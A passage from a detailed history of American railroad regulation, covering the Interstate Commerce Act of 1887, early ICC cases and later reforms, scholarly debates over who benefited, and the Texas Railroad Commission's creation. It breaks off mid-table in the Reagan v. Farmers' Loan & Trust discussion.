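Section 1 required every charge to be "reasonable and just" but set no rates and gave no method for calculating them. Section 2 dealt with the refiners' complaint by forbidding railroads to charge one customer more than another for a similar service, openly or through a rebate. Section 3 forbade any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, company, town or type of freight, though railroads could still give ministers of religion a discount.

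Section 4, the short-haul clause, barred a railroad from charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, in the same direction over the same line. The railroad could still charge the same for both. Applied to the carloads in *Wabash*, the rule would have required the railroad to lower the Gilman price, raise the Peoria price, or do both, until Gilman's was no higher than Peoria's.

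But the clause applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". If boats or other railroads competed for Peoria's freight, the company could argue that conditions there differed from those in Gilman. Lawrence had rejected that argument in Illinois, but the federal act left the question open. The act also let the new commission grant exceptions in special cases, but in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Atchison, T. & S. F. R. Co*, a federal circuit court in Southern California held that a railroad did not have to ask first. The railroad could decide for itself that conditions differed, and it broke the law only if an investigation later found that they did not.

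Section 5 banned pooling and counted each day of a pool as a separate offense. The act allowed a fine of up to $5,000 for each offense. Section 6 made railroads print their rates in large type and keep copies at every station. They had to give ten days' notice before raising a rate but could lower one at once, as long as they posted the change. They could not charge anyone more or less than the posted rate.

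These last two sections had partly opposite effects. Without pools, railroads would find it harder to keep rates high together. But the act also outlawed secret discounts, which railroads had often used to break price agreements.

The rest of the act mostly concerned the Interstate Commerce Commission. The president appointed its five members for six-year terms, with the Senate's consent. No more than three could come from one party, and none could own railroad stock or bonds. The commission could question witnesses, examine company books and demand detailed annual accounts. Anyone could complain to it, even someone who had not lost money directly. This helped small shippers, because the commission could get cost figures that the shippers could not.

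The commission could not enforce its own orders. If a railroad ignored one, the commission or the shipper had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court would accept the commission's findings as evidence, but the railroad could dispute them. The court could then order the railroad to obey and fine it up to $500 a day for refusing. A shipper could sue for damages in federal court instead of complaining to the commission, but could not do both. The final act left out the House's plan to use state courts. Congress gave the commission $100,000 to last until June 1888, and the five commissioners' salaries alone came to $37,500 a year.

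### How the short-haul clause could help railroads

Historians long treated the act as a victory for shippers. In the 1960s, revisionists including Gabriel Kolko argued that it mainly helped railroads keep their long-haul rates up. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) argues that the short-haul clause could have helped both shippers and railroads.

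Their argument depends on how the clause changes competition between railroads. Suppose two railroads serve the same river city. Each carries 4,000 carloads a year from the city, at a running cost of $10 a carload, and another 4,000 from farm stations that only it serves. Both charge $20 a carload everywhere. One considers cutting its river-city rate to $19 and expects to take 600 carloads from its rival.

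| Effect of the cut on yearly profit | No short-haul clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 less on its own 4,000 river-city carloads | –$4,000 | –$4,000 |
| $9 profit on each of 600 new carloads | +$5,400 | +$5,400 |
| $1 less on 4,000 farm carloads | $0 | –$4,000 |
| Total | +$1,400 | –$2,600 |

Without the clause, a railroad profits by cutting its long-haul rate. With the clause, it must also lower its short-haul rate for farmers, so it leaves both alone. Its rival reasons the same way, and the long-haul rate stays up without any agreement between them. In Gilligan and colleagues' model, short-haul rates fall and long-haul rates rise, unless long-haul competition was already so fierce that each railroad expected its rivals to hold their prices whatever it did. Railroad profits may rise or fall.

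The result is different when the competitor is a steamboat, which the act did not cover unless it worked with a railroad. In the earlier example of a river city served by boats, a railroad that had to charge the same everywhere would be better off giving up the river traffic, and its farm customers would save nothing. Opponents of Reagan's bill had made a version of this argument since 1878.

Gilligan and colleagues found some support for their account in railroad stock and bond prices. They found that the act benefited some railroads, especially those with a lot of short-haul traffic and little exposure to strict state laws, and they found no sign that it helped railroads cooperate. But security prices reflect only what investors expected, and in 1887 nobody knew how the commission or the courts would interpret the short-haul clause.

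*The Progressive Era* goes further and describes the whole decade of bargaining over the bill as a struggle over the form of "federal railroad cartelization". The petitions it cites don't fit that description well, because they came from oil producers and merchants attacking the railroads' rebates. A law designed mainly to serve a cartel would also be unlikely to ban pools. According to Poole and Rosenthal's *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993), railroads opposed both the pooling ban and the short-haul clause, and preferred a commission to rules enforced by courts. The act created a commission but also included both provisions they opposed.

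### Who voted for it

*Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), also by Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, attributes this mixture to the way Congress works. Committee members could block proposals they disliked, and a bill needed a majority in two chambers where the interest groups had different strengths, so neither shippers nor railroads could get everything they wanted. The three researchers tested part of this by checking whether economic conditions in House members' districts predicted their votes: the amount of railroad capital, the return on it, the value of farmland, and whether the district was a rail center or lay north and west of Chicago.

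Poole and Rosenthal thought this missed the main division. On July 30, 1886, the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill. Without their votes, it would have lost 100 to 77.

| Region | Voted for Reagan's bill over Cullom's | Voted for the final act |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 5% | 50% |
| Middle Atlantic | 18% | 75% |
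| Ohio to Wisconsin | 70% | 91% |
| Minnesota to Kansas | 56% | 87% |
| Border states | 94% | 90% |
| Former Confederacy | 93% | 91% |

Party alone doesn't explain the pattern. Democrats from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the far West voted 14 to 10 against Reagan, while 11 of the 38 Republicans from the central states supported him.

Poole and Rosenthal placed each member on a map according to his votes on every subject throughout his career, about 900 votes for someone who served three terms. One axis ran from left to right, which in the 1880s meant from opponents to supporters of large corporations. The other separated farm districts from cities. For each roll call, they drew the line across the map that best divided yes votes from no votes, and used it to predict how each member voted. They then compared these predictions with those based on economic measures of the districts.

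| House vote | Guessing that everyone joined the majority | District economics | Ideology | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Reagan's bill with Cullom's, July 27, 1886 | 55% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| Reagan's bill or Cullom's, July 30, 1886 | 56% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Take up the compromise, January 17, 1887 | 55% | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Final passage, January 21, 1887 | 83% | 82% | 84% | 84% |

On the three close votes, ideology did much better. This test was only slightly circular, because railroad votes were a small part of the record used to make the predictions. Poole and Rosenthal also drew up a simpler left-right scale from 161 earlier votes in the same Congress, only four of them about the railroad bill. It still correctly classified 87 percent of the choices between Reagan and Cullom.

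The comparison was uneven because the economic measures were averages for whole states, while each member had his own ideology score. The state averages could not distinguish a district full of grain farmers from a port city in the same state. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge this but reply that better district figures still could not explain why votes often changed when a seat passed from one party to the other.

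"Ideology" also has a narrow meaning here. A member's left-right score correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with how often he voted with Southern Democrats. The finding that ideology predicted the railroad vote therefore means little more than that members who usually sided with the South did so again. It doesn't explain why the South wanted the law.

Poole and Rosenthal offer some possible reasons. Northern investors increasingly controlled Southern railroads, so lower rates would keep money in the South. The region also had what Kolko considered the only successful railroad pool of the decade. Both are economic interests that the district measures did not capture. The House debate offers little evidence, because members spent nearly all of it on routes between Chicago and New York. Poole and Rosenthal suspect that nobody bothered to persuade Southerners who had already made up their minds.

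Southern Democrats, who supported the 1887 act, had voted 31 to 1 against the McCrary bill in 1874. General hostility to large corporations can't easily explain both votes. The bills were different, and in 1874 a Republican president would have chosen the commissioners who set Southern rates, which may have been reason enough to object. Poole and Rosenthal find that early votes on a new issue often cut across the usual divisions but later follow them, though they say nobody has adequately explained why.

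Neither method predicted the final vote much better than guessing that everyone voted yes. That guess was right 83 percent of the time, and the two methods were right 82 and 84 percent of the time. House Republicans voted 108 to 1 against taking up the compromise on January 17, 1887, but voted 90 to 25 to pass it four days later. Most members evidently wanted to be on record for a railroad law once one was certain to pass, so the earlier, closer votes are better evidence of what they preferred.

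The Senate votes show more clearly why the bill had to be a compromise. Republicans had a narrow majority there, and on January 14 most of the Republicans who voted wanted to send the bill back for changes. Democrats and a minority of Republicans defeated them, 36 to 25, and the Senate then passed the bill 43 to 15.

Farmers played a smaller part in the Interstate Commerce Act than its reputation suggests. Oliver Kelley, the Grange's founder, had hoped for an alliance of West and South against the East, and a similar alliance did pass the act. But the bill had started with oil refiners, and Southern Democrats supported it more reliably than members of Congress from the old Granger states did.

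### Did *Wabash* cause the act?

The Senate passed Cullom's bill 47 to 4 in May 1886, and the House passed Reagan's 192 to 41 in July, both before the Court decided *Wabash* on October 25. Kolko concluded that before the ruling "both the Senate and House wanted legislation and were determined to have it", and Poole and Rosenthal reached the same conclusion from reading the debates. Haney, writing in 1910, thought the decision had "no slight effect" because it made a federal law more urgent.

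Votes against railroad regulation bills did not fall after the *Wabash* ruling, as they should have if it had won over many opponents. The House recorded 41 votes against both before and after the ruling, and opposition in the Senate rose from 4 to 15. This is evidence against the idea that *Wabash* created the majority for regulation, but the comparison is imperfect because members were voting on different bills.

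Haney also thought it significant that a railroad appealed to federal power to escape a state law. But the railroad could make that argument without wanting a federal law. If only Congress could regulate its rates, and Congress had not done so, the rates would go unregulated.

*Wabash* could still have helped to end the deadlock. Before the decision in October 1886, states could keep trying to regulate interstate freight if the House and Senate failed to agree. Afterward, interstate freight would go unregulated unless Congress passed a law. Reagan's supporters therefore had more reason to accept Cullom's commission, while the railroads had less reason to accept any law. Poole and Rosenthal point out that the House votes can't be used to test this, because both the bill and the consequences of rejecting it changed between July and January. The House did accept a commission after voting one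 down in 1885 and preferring Reagan's bill in 1886. *Wabash* may have hastened that concession, but Republicans controlled the Senate, so Reagan would probably have had to make it anyway.

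## The Interstate Commerce Commission at work, 1887–1920

The Interstate Commerce Commission began work in the spring of 1887, and its five members soon elected Thomas Cooley as their head, according to Lehman and Phelps's *Interstate Commerce Commission*. Cooley had been chief justice of Michigan, and he ran the commission much like a court. It heard complaints, published its findings and told railroads to stop whatever it found unlawful, but it had to sue any railroad that refused.

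Cooley's commission claimed little power over prices. In July 1887 it said it could not "make rates generally" and could only decide whether a railroad's own rates broke the law. In another early case, Cooley held that the commission could not order a railroad to raise its rates, even if they were low enough to ruin the company. He also ruled, as federal courts later did, that a railroad needed no permission to use the exception in the short-haul clause. But the commission accepted few excuses. Gilligan and colleagues note that it granted some temporary exemptions in its first months and extended none of them.

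The Interstate Commerce Act seems to have changed what railroads charged. Even scholars who think the act served the railroads accept that short-haul rates fell after it passed. Long-haul rates rose somewhat. The commission later claimed that flagrant discrimination against local shippers had ended except in parts of the Southeast. It was judging its own work, but the claim is consistent with the fall in short-haul rates.

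Cooley also brought in an economist, Henry Carter Adams, to produce statistics and accounting reports on the railroads (Novak 2023, *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*). Congress later used the commission's accident figures to justify a safety law.

The commission's main weakness was that railroads could ignore an order, wait for the lawsuit and then give the court evidence that the commission had never seen. George Edmunds, a former senator who argued for the commission, called this "lying by" and said it was the railroads' custom. The process was also slow. The Board of Trade of Troy, Alabama, complained about its freight rates in June 1892 and won an order in August 1893, but lost in the Supreme Court in November 1897.

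### Two defeats in 1897

Merchants' organizations in Cincinnati and Chicago complained that railroads favored eastern cities and charged too much to carry goods to the South. In May 1894 the commission agreed and set maximum rates for six classes of freight from the two cities to eight southern ones, 96 rates in all. The order capped first-class freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta, for example, at 86 cents per hundred pounds, but the railroads ignored it.

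The dispute ended on May 24, 1897, with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, usually called the Maximum Rate case. Justice David Brewer, who had dissented when the Court upheld New York's cap on elevator charges, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that courts judge whether past rates were reasonable, while legislatures set future rates. Congress could give a commission the power to set rates, but only in plain words. Many states had done this, including Georgia, whose law told its commissioners to "make reasonable and just rates", but the federal act contained nothing similar. It let railroads change their own rates after giving notice, and Brewer thought it absurd for a court to enforce a rate that the railroad was free to change.

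Edmunds had argued that nobody can call a rate unreasonable without some idea of what is reasonable. He asked whether a railroad that overcharged by twenty cents and then cut its rate by five had made amends. An order that merely told the railroad to be reasonable would amount to "a moral lecture".

Brewer had the better reading of the text. The House had put the power to set rates into its 1874 bill, and John Reagan had not wanted his own bill to set them. But Edmunds was right about the consequences. The commission could still condemn a rate, but the railroad could replace it with a slightly lower one, and the shipper would have to start again.

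The Court had listed enforcing the short-haul clause among the commission's remaining duties. Less than six months later, the Court weakened that clause too, in the Troy case. Troy was 52 miles closer to the eastern markets than Montgomery, and freight for Montgomery on the Alabama Midland line passed through Troy. Yet Troy's merchants paid 47 cents per hundred pounds to send cotton to the Atlantic ports, while Montgomery's paid 40, a difference of 35 cents on a 500-pound bale.

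The railroads pointed to the Alabama River, which runs past Montgomery. Boats carried little freight there by the 1890s, but they could carry more if the railroads raised their rates. Montgomery also had more railroads than Troy. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such competition could make conditions at the two towns different enough to excuse the higher short-haul rate. The justices used Cooley's 1887 ruling against his own commission, quoting it to show that the railroad had not needed permission. They also held that judges could hear new evidence and decide the facts for themselves.

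The ruling made some economic sense, because forcing a railroad to give up river traffic may not save its other customers anything. But an exception for competition could excuse most of what the clause banned, although the justices said competition would not always be an excuse. In this case, the appeals court had praised the railroads' traffic association for "honestly" controlling competition, so the companies were blaming low rates at Montgomery on competition while setting their rates together.

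Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in both cases, writing in the second that the Court had gone far toward making the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

The law still protected a shipper whose railroad gave secret discounts to a rival. On the day of the Maximum Rate ruling, the Supreme Court held that the Baltimore & Ohio had broken the law by paying one Pittsburgh customer's cartage costs, even though a competing railroad could deliver straight to his warehouse. But *ICC v. Detroit, G.H. & M. Ry. Co.*, decided the same day, allowed a railroad to give free cartage to merchants in one town but not to those in another 33 miles away. Towns, which had brought many of the original complaints against railroads, got much less protection than individual shippers.

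Between 1897 and 1906 the commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court, according to an encyclopedia entry on the two cases called *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. Farmers had little to do with these lawsuits. Boards of trade and other merchants' groups brought the complaints from Cincinnati, Chicago and Troy, and the Chattanooga Board of Trade brought the complaint in a later case, according to Justia's text of that case.

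### Congress repairs the act

Congress restored the commission's powers in stages. Matthew Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (2025) treats the laws of 1903 to 1910 as direct responses to the commission's defeats in 1897.

| Act | Main power or rule it added | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Elkins Act, 1903 | A stronger ban on rebates, covering shippers who took them, and stricter enforcement of published rates | Secret discounts had survived the 1887 ban |
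| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Power to set maximum rates for the future | The Maximum Rate ruling |
| Mann–Elkins Act, 1910 | Power to suspend new rates during an investigation, and a short-haul clause without the "similar circumstances" wording | Increases took effect before anyone had judged them, and the Troy ruling had weakened the clause |
| Transportation Act, 1920 | Power to set minimum rates, approve pools and control the opening and closing of lines | Rate wars and financially weak railroads |

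Railroads, which were losing money on rebates to their largest customers, supported the Elkins Act, but they fought the Hepburn Act hard. In a pamphlet, Hines (1905), a Louisville lawyer, asked whether courts could instead name a lawful rate whenever they condemned an unlawful one. This would have closed the gap that Edmunds had complained about, but shippers would still have had to sue to get a lower rate. Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates, and from 1906 a railroad that disliked one had to go to court to stop it.

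The Hepburn Act also barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. This rule was first meant to protect independent coal mines from railroad-owned ones. Wilson (2019), in *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, explains that timber companies successfully lobbied for an exemption and that the Supreme Court read the rule so narrowly that it hardly applied outside coal.

Unlike the earlier acts, the 1920 act told the commission to set rates that would give railroads a fair return and to plan their merger into a few large systems. In the commission's first years, Cooley had said that it could not stop a railroad from charging too little, but the 1920 act gave it that power.

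### The campaign for safer trains

Congress acted on railroad accidents a decade before it began to repair the rate law. In December 1892 President Benjamin Harrison gave Congress the commission's figures for the year to June 1891, which showed that 2,660 railroad employees had died at work and 26,140 had been injured. Coupling and uncoupling cars caused nearly 16 percent of the deaths (about 420) and over 36 percent of the injuries (about 9,400). To couple two cars, a brakeman had to stand between them as they came together, guide an iron link into a socket and drop a pin through it. Brakemen also climbed along the roofs of moving trains to turn the hand brakes.

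Automatic couplers and air brakes already existed. But freight cars traveled over many companies' lines, and the railroads used 47 kinds of coupler, so a company that bought better couplers gained little until others bought compatible ones. Employers also had less reason to pay for safer equipment because courts often held that workers had accepted the dangers of the job.

The best-known campaigner was Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner, who spent years pressing railroads and legislators to adopt the new equipment. His main allies were the trainmen's unions, along with state and federal railroad commissioners. The merchants who fought over rates had no particular stake in how brakemen coupled cars.

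Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. It gave railroads until 1898 to fit couplers that locked on contact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. Each train also needed enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Railroads had to add handholds too. Each violation carried a $100 fine. A worker hurt by unlawful equipment no longer lost his claim merely because he had known of the danger and kept working. The commission later extended the main deadline to August 1900.

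Coupling injuries fell steeply as the new equipment spread, though falls and collisions continued to kill many railroad workers. The Supreme Court read the safety law more broadly than the rate law. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), a brakeman had lost his hand while joining a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not lock together. A lower court ruled that this satisfied the act, but the justices unanimously disagreed. Safety was in one respect easier to regulate than rates, because an inspector could see whether a coupler worked but not whether a rate was reasonable.

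### Shippers, railroads or both?

Kolko thought the 1887 act mainly helped the railroads, and in 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries in general use regulation to limit competition. When a regulator serves the industry it was set up to control, the problem is usually called regulatory capture.

The main evidence that the railroads captured the commission early is that long-haul rates became higher and steadier after 1887. Among later economists, Richard Zerbe doubted the statistics, and Thomas Ulen thought strong demand for freight could have made the railroads' private agreements easier to keep.

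Some shippers also wanted higher long-haul rates. Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025) quotes William Dean, a St. Paul trader, who told the Senate's investigating committee that more expensive transport to the seaboard would encourage factories to open farther west. J. M. Joseph, an Iowa farmer, complained to the same committee that railroads wanted "to keep us producers of raw material". He thought high local rates on coal and timber hurt Iowa more than the cost of sending grain out of the state. Because people like Dean stood to benefit from higher long-haul rates, a rise in those rates doesn't by itself show that railroads controlled the commission.

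Matthew Buck accepts that railroads influenced the 1887 act but points out that they would have preferred a much weaker commission than the one they eventually got. Cooley's refusal to raise ruinously low rates is also hard to explain if the commission's job was to run a cartel.

Gilligan and colleagues tried to settle the question by asking what investors thought. If a law will raise a company's future profits, its stock should rise as soon as investors expect the law. They took monthly stock returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and for coal companies, which shipped much of their product over short hauls. For each group, they estimated an equation that can be written as

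r = a + bM + cX + wW + sS + e

where r is the group's return above a short-term interest rate, M is the same measure for industrial stocks, and X stands for changes in bank clearings, iron output and prices. W equals 1 in October and November 1886, when the Court decided *Wabash* and made a federal law more likely, and 0 in other months. S equals 1 in April and May 1887, when the commission began to interpret the short-haul clause. The last term, e, is random variation. The numbers that matter are w and s, the extra monthly returns that general business conditions do not explain.

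| Group of stocks | *Wabash* ruling (w) | Commission's start (s) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| Railroads between Chicago and the East | 3.3% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Iowa Pool railroads | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Southern railroads | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Western railroads | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.1% |

(The study's text gives 13.1 percent for the Southern railroads, but its own estimates add up to 10.1.)

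Every estimate is positive, so investors seem to have expected both coal shippers and railroads to gain. Only the estimates for the coal companies, the Chicago lines and the Southern railroads are statistically significant. Gilligan and colleagues put the railroads' total gain at $461.3 million, but they call the calculation crude.

The *Wabash* results may also reflect the end of state control over interstate rates, which was good news for railroads whether or not Congress acted. That can't explain why coal stocks rose, but coal companies were an imperfect substitute for farmers, who had no stock price. Some coal companies also had close ties to the railroads, as the later fight over railroad-owned mines showed.

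The study's finding that the act did not help railroads cooperate rests on weaker evidence. Railroads gained more where their return on capital was higher, but no more where cartels had been unstable and most needed help. Gilligan and colleagues took a high return on capital as a sign of local monopoly. However, they compared only five groups of railroads, and they measured return on capital as revenue divided by capital, without deducting costs, so a busy line in a competitive market could score as highly as a monopoly. The stock prices are fair evidence that some shippers and some railroads expected to gain from the act, but much poorer evidence of why they expected to.

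### The case against the commission, and its defenders

Critics of the commission have better evidence from its later years. In 1935 Congress gave it control of interstate trucking. New trucking companies then found it very hard to get permits, according to *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation* (Boehm, 2024), which draws on the economic historian Thomas Gale Moore.

Wilson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, describes two cases in which the Interstate Commerce Commission kept railroad rates up. In the 1950s the Southern Railroad developed a more efficient grain car and later asked to cut its rates by 60 percent. To protect barge companies, the commission allowed a cut of only 53.5 percent, so grain that had cost $100 to ship would cost $46.50 instead of $40. The railroad won in the Supreme Court, but only after customers had paid the higher rates for four years.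 In 1965 the commission stopped two railroads from matching barge and truck prices for carrying steel from Pittsburgh to Kentucky, and the Court agreed with the commission.

Congress began loosening control of railroads and trucks in the late 1970s. At the end of 1995 it replaced the commission with the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates only railroads and has less power over them than the commission had, according to Stone and Landry's *Sunsetting the ICC*. Boehm cites a railroad trade group's figure that average rail rates have fallen 40 percent after inflation in forty years. A study that Wilson cites found that most rates rose at first, but that most types of freight had lower rates by 1988. Trucking offers a cleaner comparison, because Texas still regulated trucks within the state. The Federal Trade Commission found in 1989 that rates on deregulated routes were about 40 percent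 lower than on an equivalent Texas route.

This is strong evidence against minimum rates and limits on new competitors. But the commission got those powers in 1920 and 1935, and shippers had not asked for them in the 1880s. Boehm's claim that railroads captured the commission "quickly" is harder to believe. His article is illustrated with a 1914 cartoon that shows railroad companies asking the commission for permission to raise their rates.

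Novak and other defenders think price is too narrow a test. Novak sees railroad regulation as part of a democratic movement against private economic power, in which voters wanted some control over companies they had no choice but to use. Adams, the commission's statistician, thought some monopolies were unavoidable, and the choice was between a monopoly that answered to nobody and one that the law managed for the public. These arguments explain why people wanted a commission, but they don't show that it still served them in 1965, when it was protecting barge and truck companies from cheaper trains.

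Matthew Buck replies, more practically, that deregulation brought gains but also did harm that average rates do not capture. One pair of railroads in the eastern United States and another in the western now each control at least 80 percent of their market. From 2010 to 2023 the largest railroads earned $344 billion and returned almost $270 billion of it to shareholders, while customers complained of poor service and smaller towns lost access to trains. Buck would enforce the common carrier's duty to serve, which Congress kept in a weaker form, without restoring the whole of the old system.

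*Developmental Tracks* credits rate regulation with helping the Midwest industrialize. Manufacturing jobs there grew from about 125,000 in 1860 to over 1.1 million in 1900 and 2.2 million in 1920. However, much of that growth came before 1906, at a time when the federal commission could not set rates and three of the four Granger states had weakened or repealed their original rate laws. Regulation may have helped some towns keep their factories, but these totals don't show how much of the growth came from regulation rather than from coal, iron, immigration or the railroads themselves.

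## The Farmers' Alliance and the Texas Railroad Commission, 1886–1894

In 1891 Texas created a railroad commission that could set rates, fifteen years before Congress gave the federal commission that power. Much of the pressure for it came from the Farmers' Alliance, which began in Texas and became the second large farmers' organization, after the Grange. The Alliance had about 700 local lodges by August 1885 and about 100,000 members in Texas by the spring of 1887.

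### What the Alliance added to the Grange's methods

The Alliance sent people out to recruit, whereas the Grange's lecturers mainly arranged talks for their own lodges. In the spring of 1887, the Alliance's national president, Charles Macune, sent organizers into eight states, from Missouri to Florida. KSGenWeb's *Farmers Alliance*, a page on a Kansas local history site, reports that the national body had only about $500 at the time and borrowed from the Texas Alliance. Six of the eight states sent delegates to the national meeting in Shreveport, Louisiana, that October. The officers there included a lecturer and an assistant lecturer, according to the *Proceedings of the National Farmers' Alliance and Co-Operative Union of America*.

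The Texas Alliance also had a weekly newspaper, The Southern Mercury, with offices in the Alliance Exchange Building in Dallas. The exchange, a statewide cooperative with a nominal capital of $500,000, handled members' business alongside Alliance stores and cotton yards. It was far larger than most Grange ventures but failed for similar reasons. Merchants fought it, its managers made mistakes, and it tried to do too much at once.

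The Alliance's written demands on candidates had a more lasting effect. In August 1886 its Texas delegates met in Cleburne and adopted sixteen demands, reprinted in Winkler's *Platforms of Political Parties in Texas* (1916). They wanted a federal law that based freight rates on distance, whatever the size of the shipment, and banned rebates and pools. They also wanted the state to tax railroads on the full face value of any stock that paid dividends, so a company that inflated its stock would pay tax on the inflated figure. They did not yet ask for a state railroad commission.

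The delegates ordered 50,000 copies for the local lodges. Each delegate was also to give a copy to every candidate for the legislature or Congress and ask for the candidate's endorsement. The Grange, by contrast, had forbidden its lodges even to discuss candidates' merits.

A week later, the Texas Democratic convention promised to stop unjust discrimination by railroads and to let the state inspect the railroads' books. Seven members of the platform committee wanted the party to condemn secret societies that tried to work through it, but the convention set their report aside.

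In 1888 the Alliance asked Texas to set maximum rates that allowed only "a reasonable income on the money actually invested in the road". Brandeis proposed much the same rule to the Supreme Court 35 years later.

### Two Alliances

The Alliance admitted only white farmers. Black farmers founded the Colored Farmers' Alliance in Houston County, Texas, in December 1886. Its president, J. J. Shuffer, and secretary, H. S. Spencer, were Black farmers with small plots in East Texas, but its general superintendent and spokesman, Richard Humphrey, was white, according to the encyclopedia entry *Colored Farmers' Alliance*. In 1891 Humphrey estimated the organization's membership at 1.2 million, which may well be too high.

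Lower freight rates would have helped both groups, but wages divided them. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *National Farmers Alliance and Industrial Union of America*, many members of the Colored Alliance worked as farmhands for members of the white one. In September 1891 Humphrey called on cotton pickers across the South to strike for higher pay. A white mob crushed the strike in Lee County, Arkansas. The same encyclopedia's *Cotton Pickers Strike of 1891* reports that one white man and more than twelve African Americans died.

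The division also weakened farmers at the polls. Most Black voters in the South were Republicans, and about half of the roughly 400 delegates to the Texas Republican convention of 1882 were Black. A white Alliance that worked through the Democratic Party left these voters out. When some Alliance members later tried to build a third party, they needed Black votes, and Democrats could attack them for seeking those votes. The Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Colored Farmers' Alliance and Laborers' Union, Tennessee* describes how Democrats in that state used Black voters' ties to the Republican Party to discredit the Alliance. Cooperation was still possible in some places. Goodwyn (2020), in *Populist Dreams and Negro Rights*, studies interracial politics in Grimes County, a cotton-growing area north of Houston where the third party had a lasting presence.

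### Hogg's campaign

By 1888 Texas farmers disagreed about whether to work through the Democrats. In July a "Nonpartisan" convention in Fort Worth called for public ownership of railroads and telegraphs, on the model of the post office, and nominated Alliance leader Evan Jones for governor. Some other Alliance leaders opposed running a separate ticket, and Jones declined. The Prohibition Party's candidate took his place and won about 28 percent of the vote.

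Some businessmen also supported regulation. In July 1889 manufacturers and wholesale merchants met in Dallas for a Freight Rate Convention. In their resolutions, they complained that grain was going to waste on Texas farms because it cost too much to ship, and that high rates kept the state from making furniture and railroad cars out of its own timber. J. M. Perdue, who had served on the committee for the Cleburne demands, helped draft the resolutions. The chairman was Thomas Brown, a legislator who had sponsored a railroad commission bill that year.

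The Texas House passed a commission bill in 1889, but the Senate rejected it as unconstitutional. Supporters therefore needed a constitutional amendment, which went to the voters in 1890. Their candidate for governor was James Hogg, the Democratic attorney general, famous for suing corporations. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Fight for the Commission* notes that some people took his success in court as proof that the state needed no commission. Hogg, however, had concluded that lawsuits were too slow and expensive. In heavily Democratic Texas, he was almost certain to become governor once he had the party's nomination.

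The railroads warned, as they had in Wisconsin and Iowa, that regulation would mean less construction. The railroad owner Jay Gould toured Texas and talked about the depots and packing plants he planned to build, implying that he would drop them if the amendment passed. The Missouri, Kansas & Texas laid off workers and said it would build nothing more until after the election.

This time the warning did not persuade most voters. Hogg won 76 percent of the vote, and the amendment passed by 181,954 to 73,106. About 88,000 more people voted for governor than on the amendment, but the amendment would have passed even if all of them had voted against it.

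The next fight was over who would choose the commissioners. Hogg wanted to appoint them, to keep them out of electoral politics. The railroads' allies preferred elections, perhaps because they thought elected commissioners would be easier to control. Lobbyists gave legislators steak and liquor every night and let them win at cards. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that the Senate nevertheless passed the bill 26 to 0, with five abstentions, and Hogg got his appointed commission.

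### What the commission could do

The 1891 act required the three commissioners to sort freight into classes and set a reasonable rate for each class on each railroad. They could set different rates for different lines. If a shipment used two companies' tracks, the commissioners could set the joint rate and divide the money when the companies could not agree. Before setting rates, they had to give each railroad ten days' notice and a hearing.

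The act also dealt with the old problem that a small shipper could not prove what a fair rate was. In a lawsuit between a shipper and a railroad, the court had to accept the commission's rate as fair. A railroad that objected had to sue the commission and prove its case by "clear and satisfactory evidence". Anyone who charged more than the official rate owed the state a penalty of $100 to $5,000, and the overcharged shipper could recover damages plus $125 to $500.

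John Reagan, a leading author of the Interstate Commerce Act, left the U.S. Senate at 73 to chair the commission because of these powers. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *John H. Reagan and Early Regulation*, 33 states already had railroad commissions, but many could only investigate and report. The same history describes the Texas commission as a copy of the federal one, but the Texas act expressly granted the power to set future rates, while the federal act did not. Reagan had changed his mind about commissions, since he had resisted creating one when he was in Congress.

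Hogg's other two appointees were a judge and a former speaker of the Texas House. The Alliance was angry that he had not chosen a farmer. It also wanted more than Hogg would support, including cheap federal loans on crops stored in government warehouses. The Populist Party held its first Texas convention in August 1891, two months after the commission first met.

George Clark, a railroad lawyer who wanted voters to elect the commissioners, also challenged Hogg for governor in 1892. The Democrats split and held two conventions in Houston on the same day. Hogg won the election, but he had already agreed to let voters choose the commissioners. By 1894 the commissioners were elected officials with six-year terms.

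### Reagan v. Farmers' Loan & Trust

The commission quickly cut rates, by 5 percent for cement and by almost 55 percent for carloads of grain on one railroad, the International & Great Northern. In April 1892 the Farmers' Loan & Trust Company sued in federal court. The company was an out-of-state trustee for investors who held about $7 million of the railroad's second-mortgage bonds, and despite its name it did not represent farmers. The railroad took the investors' side. The court blocked the commission's rates and forbade it to issue new ones for the railroad.

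The figures in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion show that the railroad was struggling financially before the commission changed its rates. It owed about $15 million in bonds at 6 percent interest.

| Year | Earnings | Operating expenses | Left over | Interest due | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | $3,488,185 | $2,629,453 | $858,732 | $900,480 | $41,748 |
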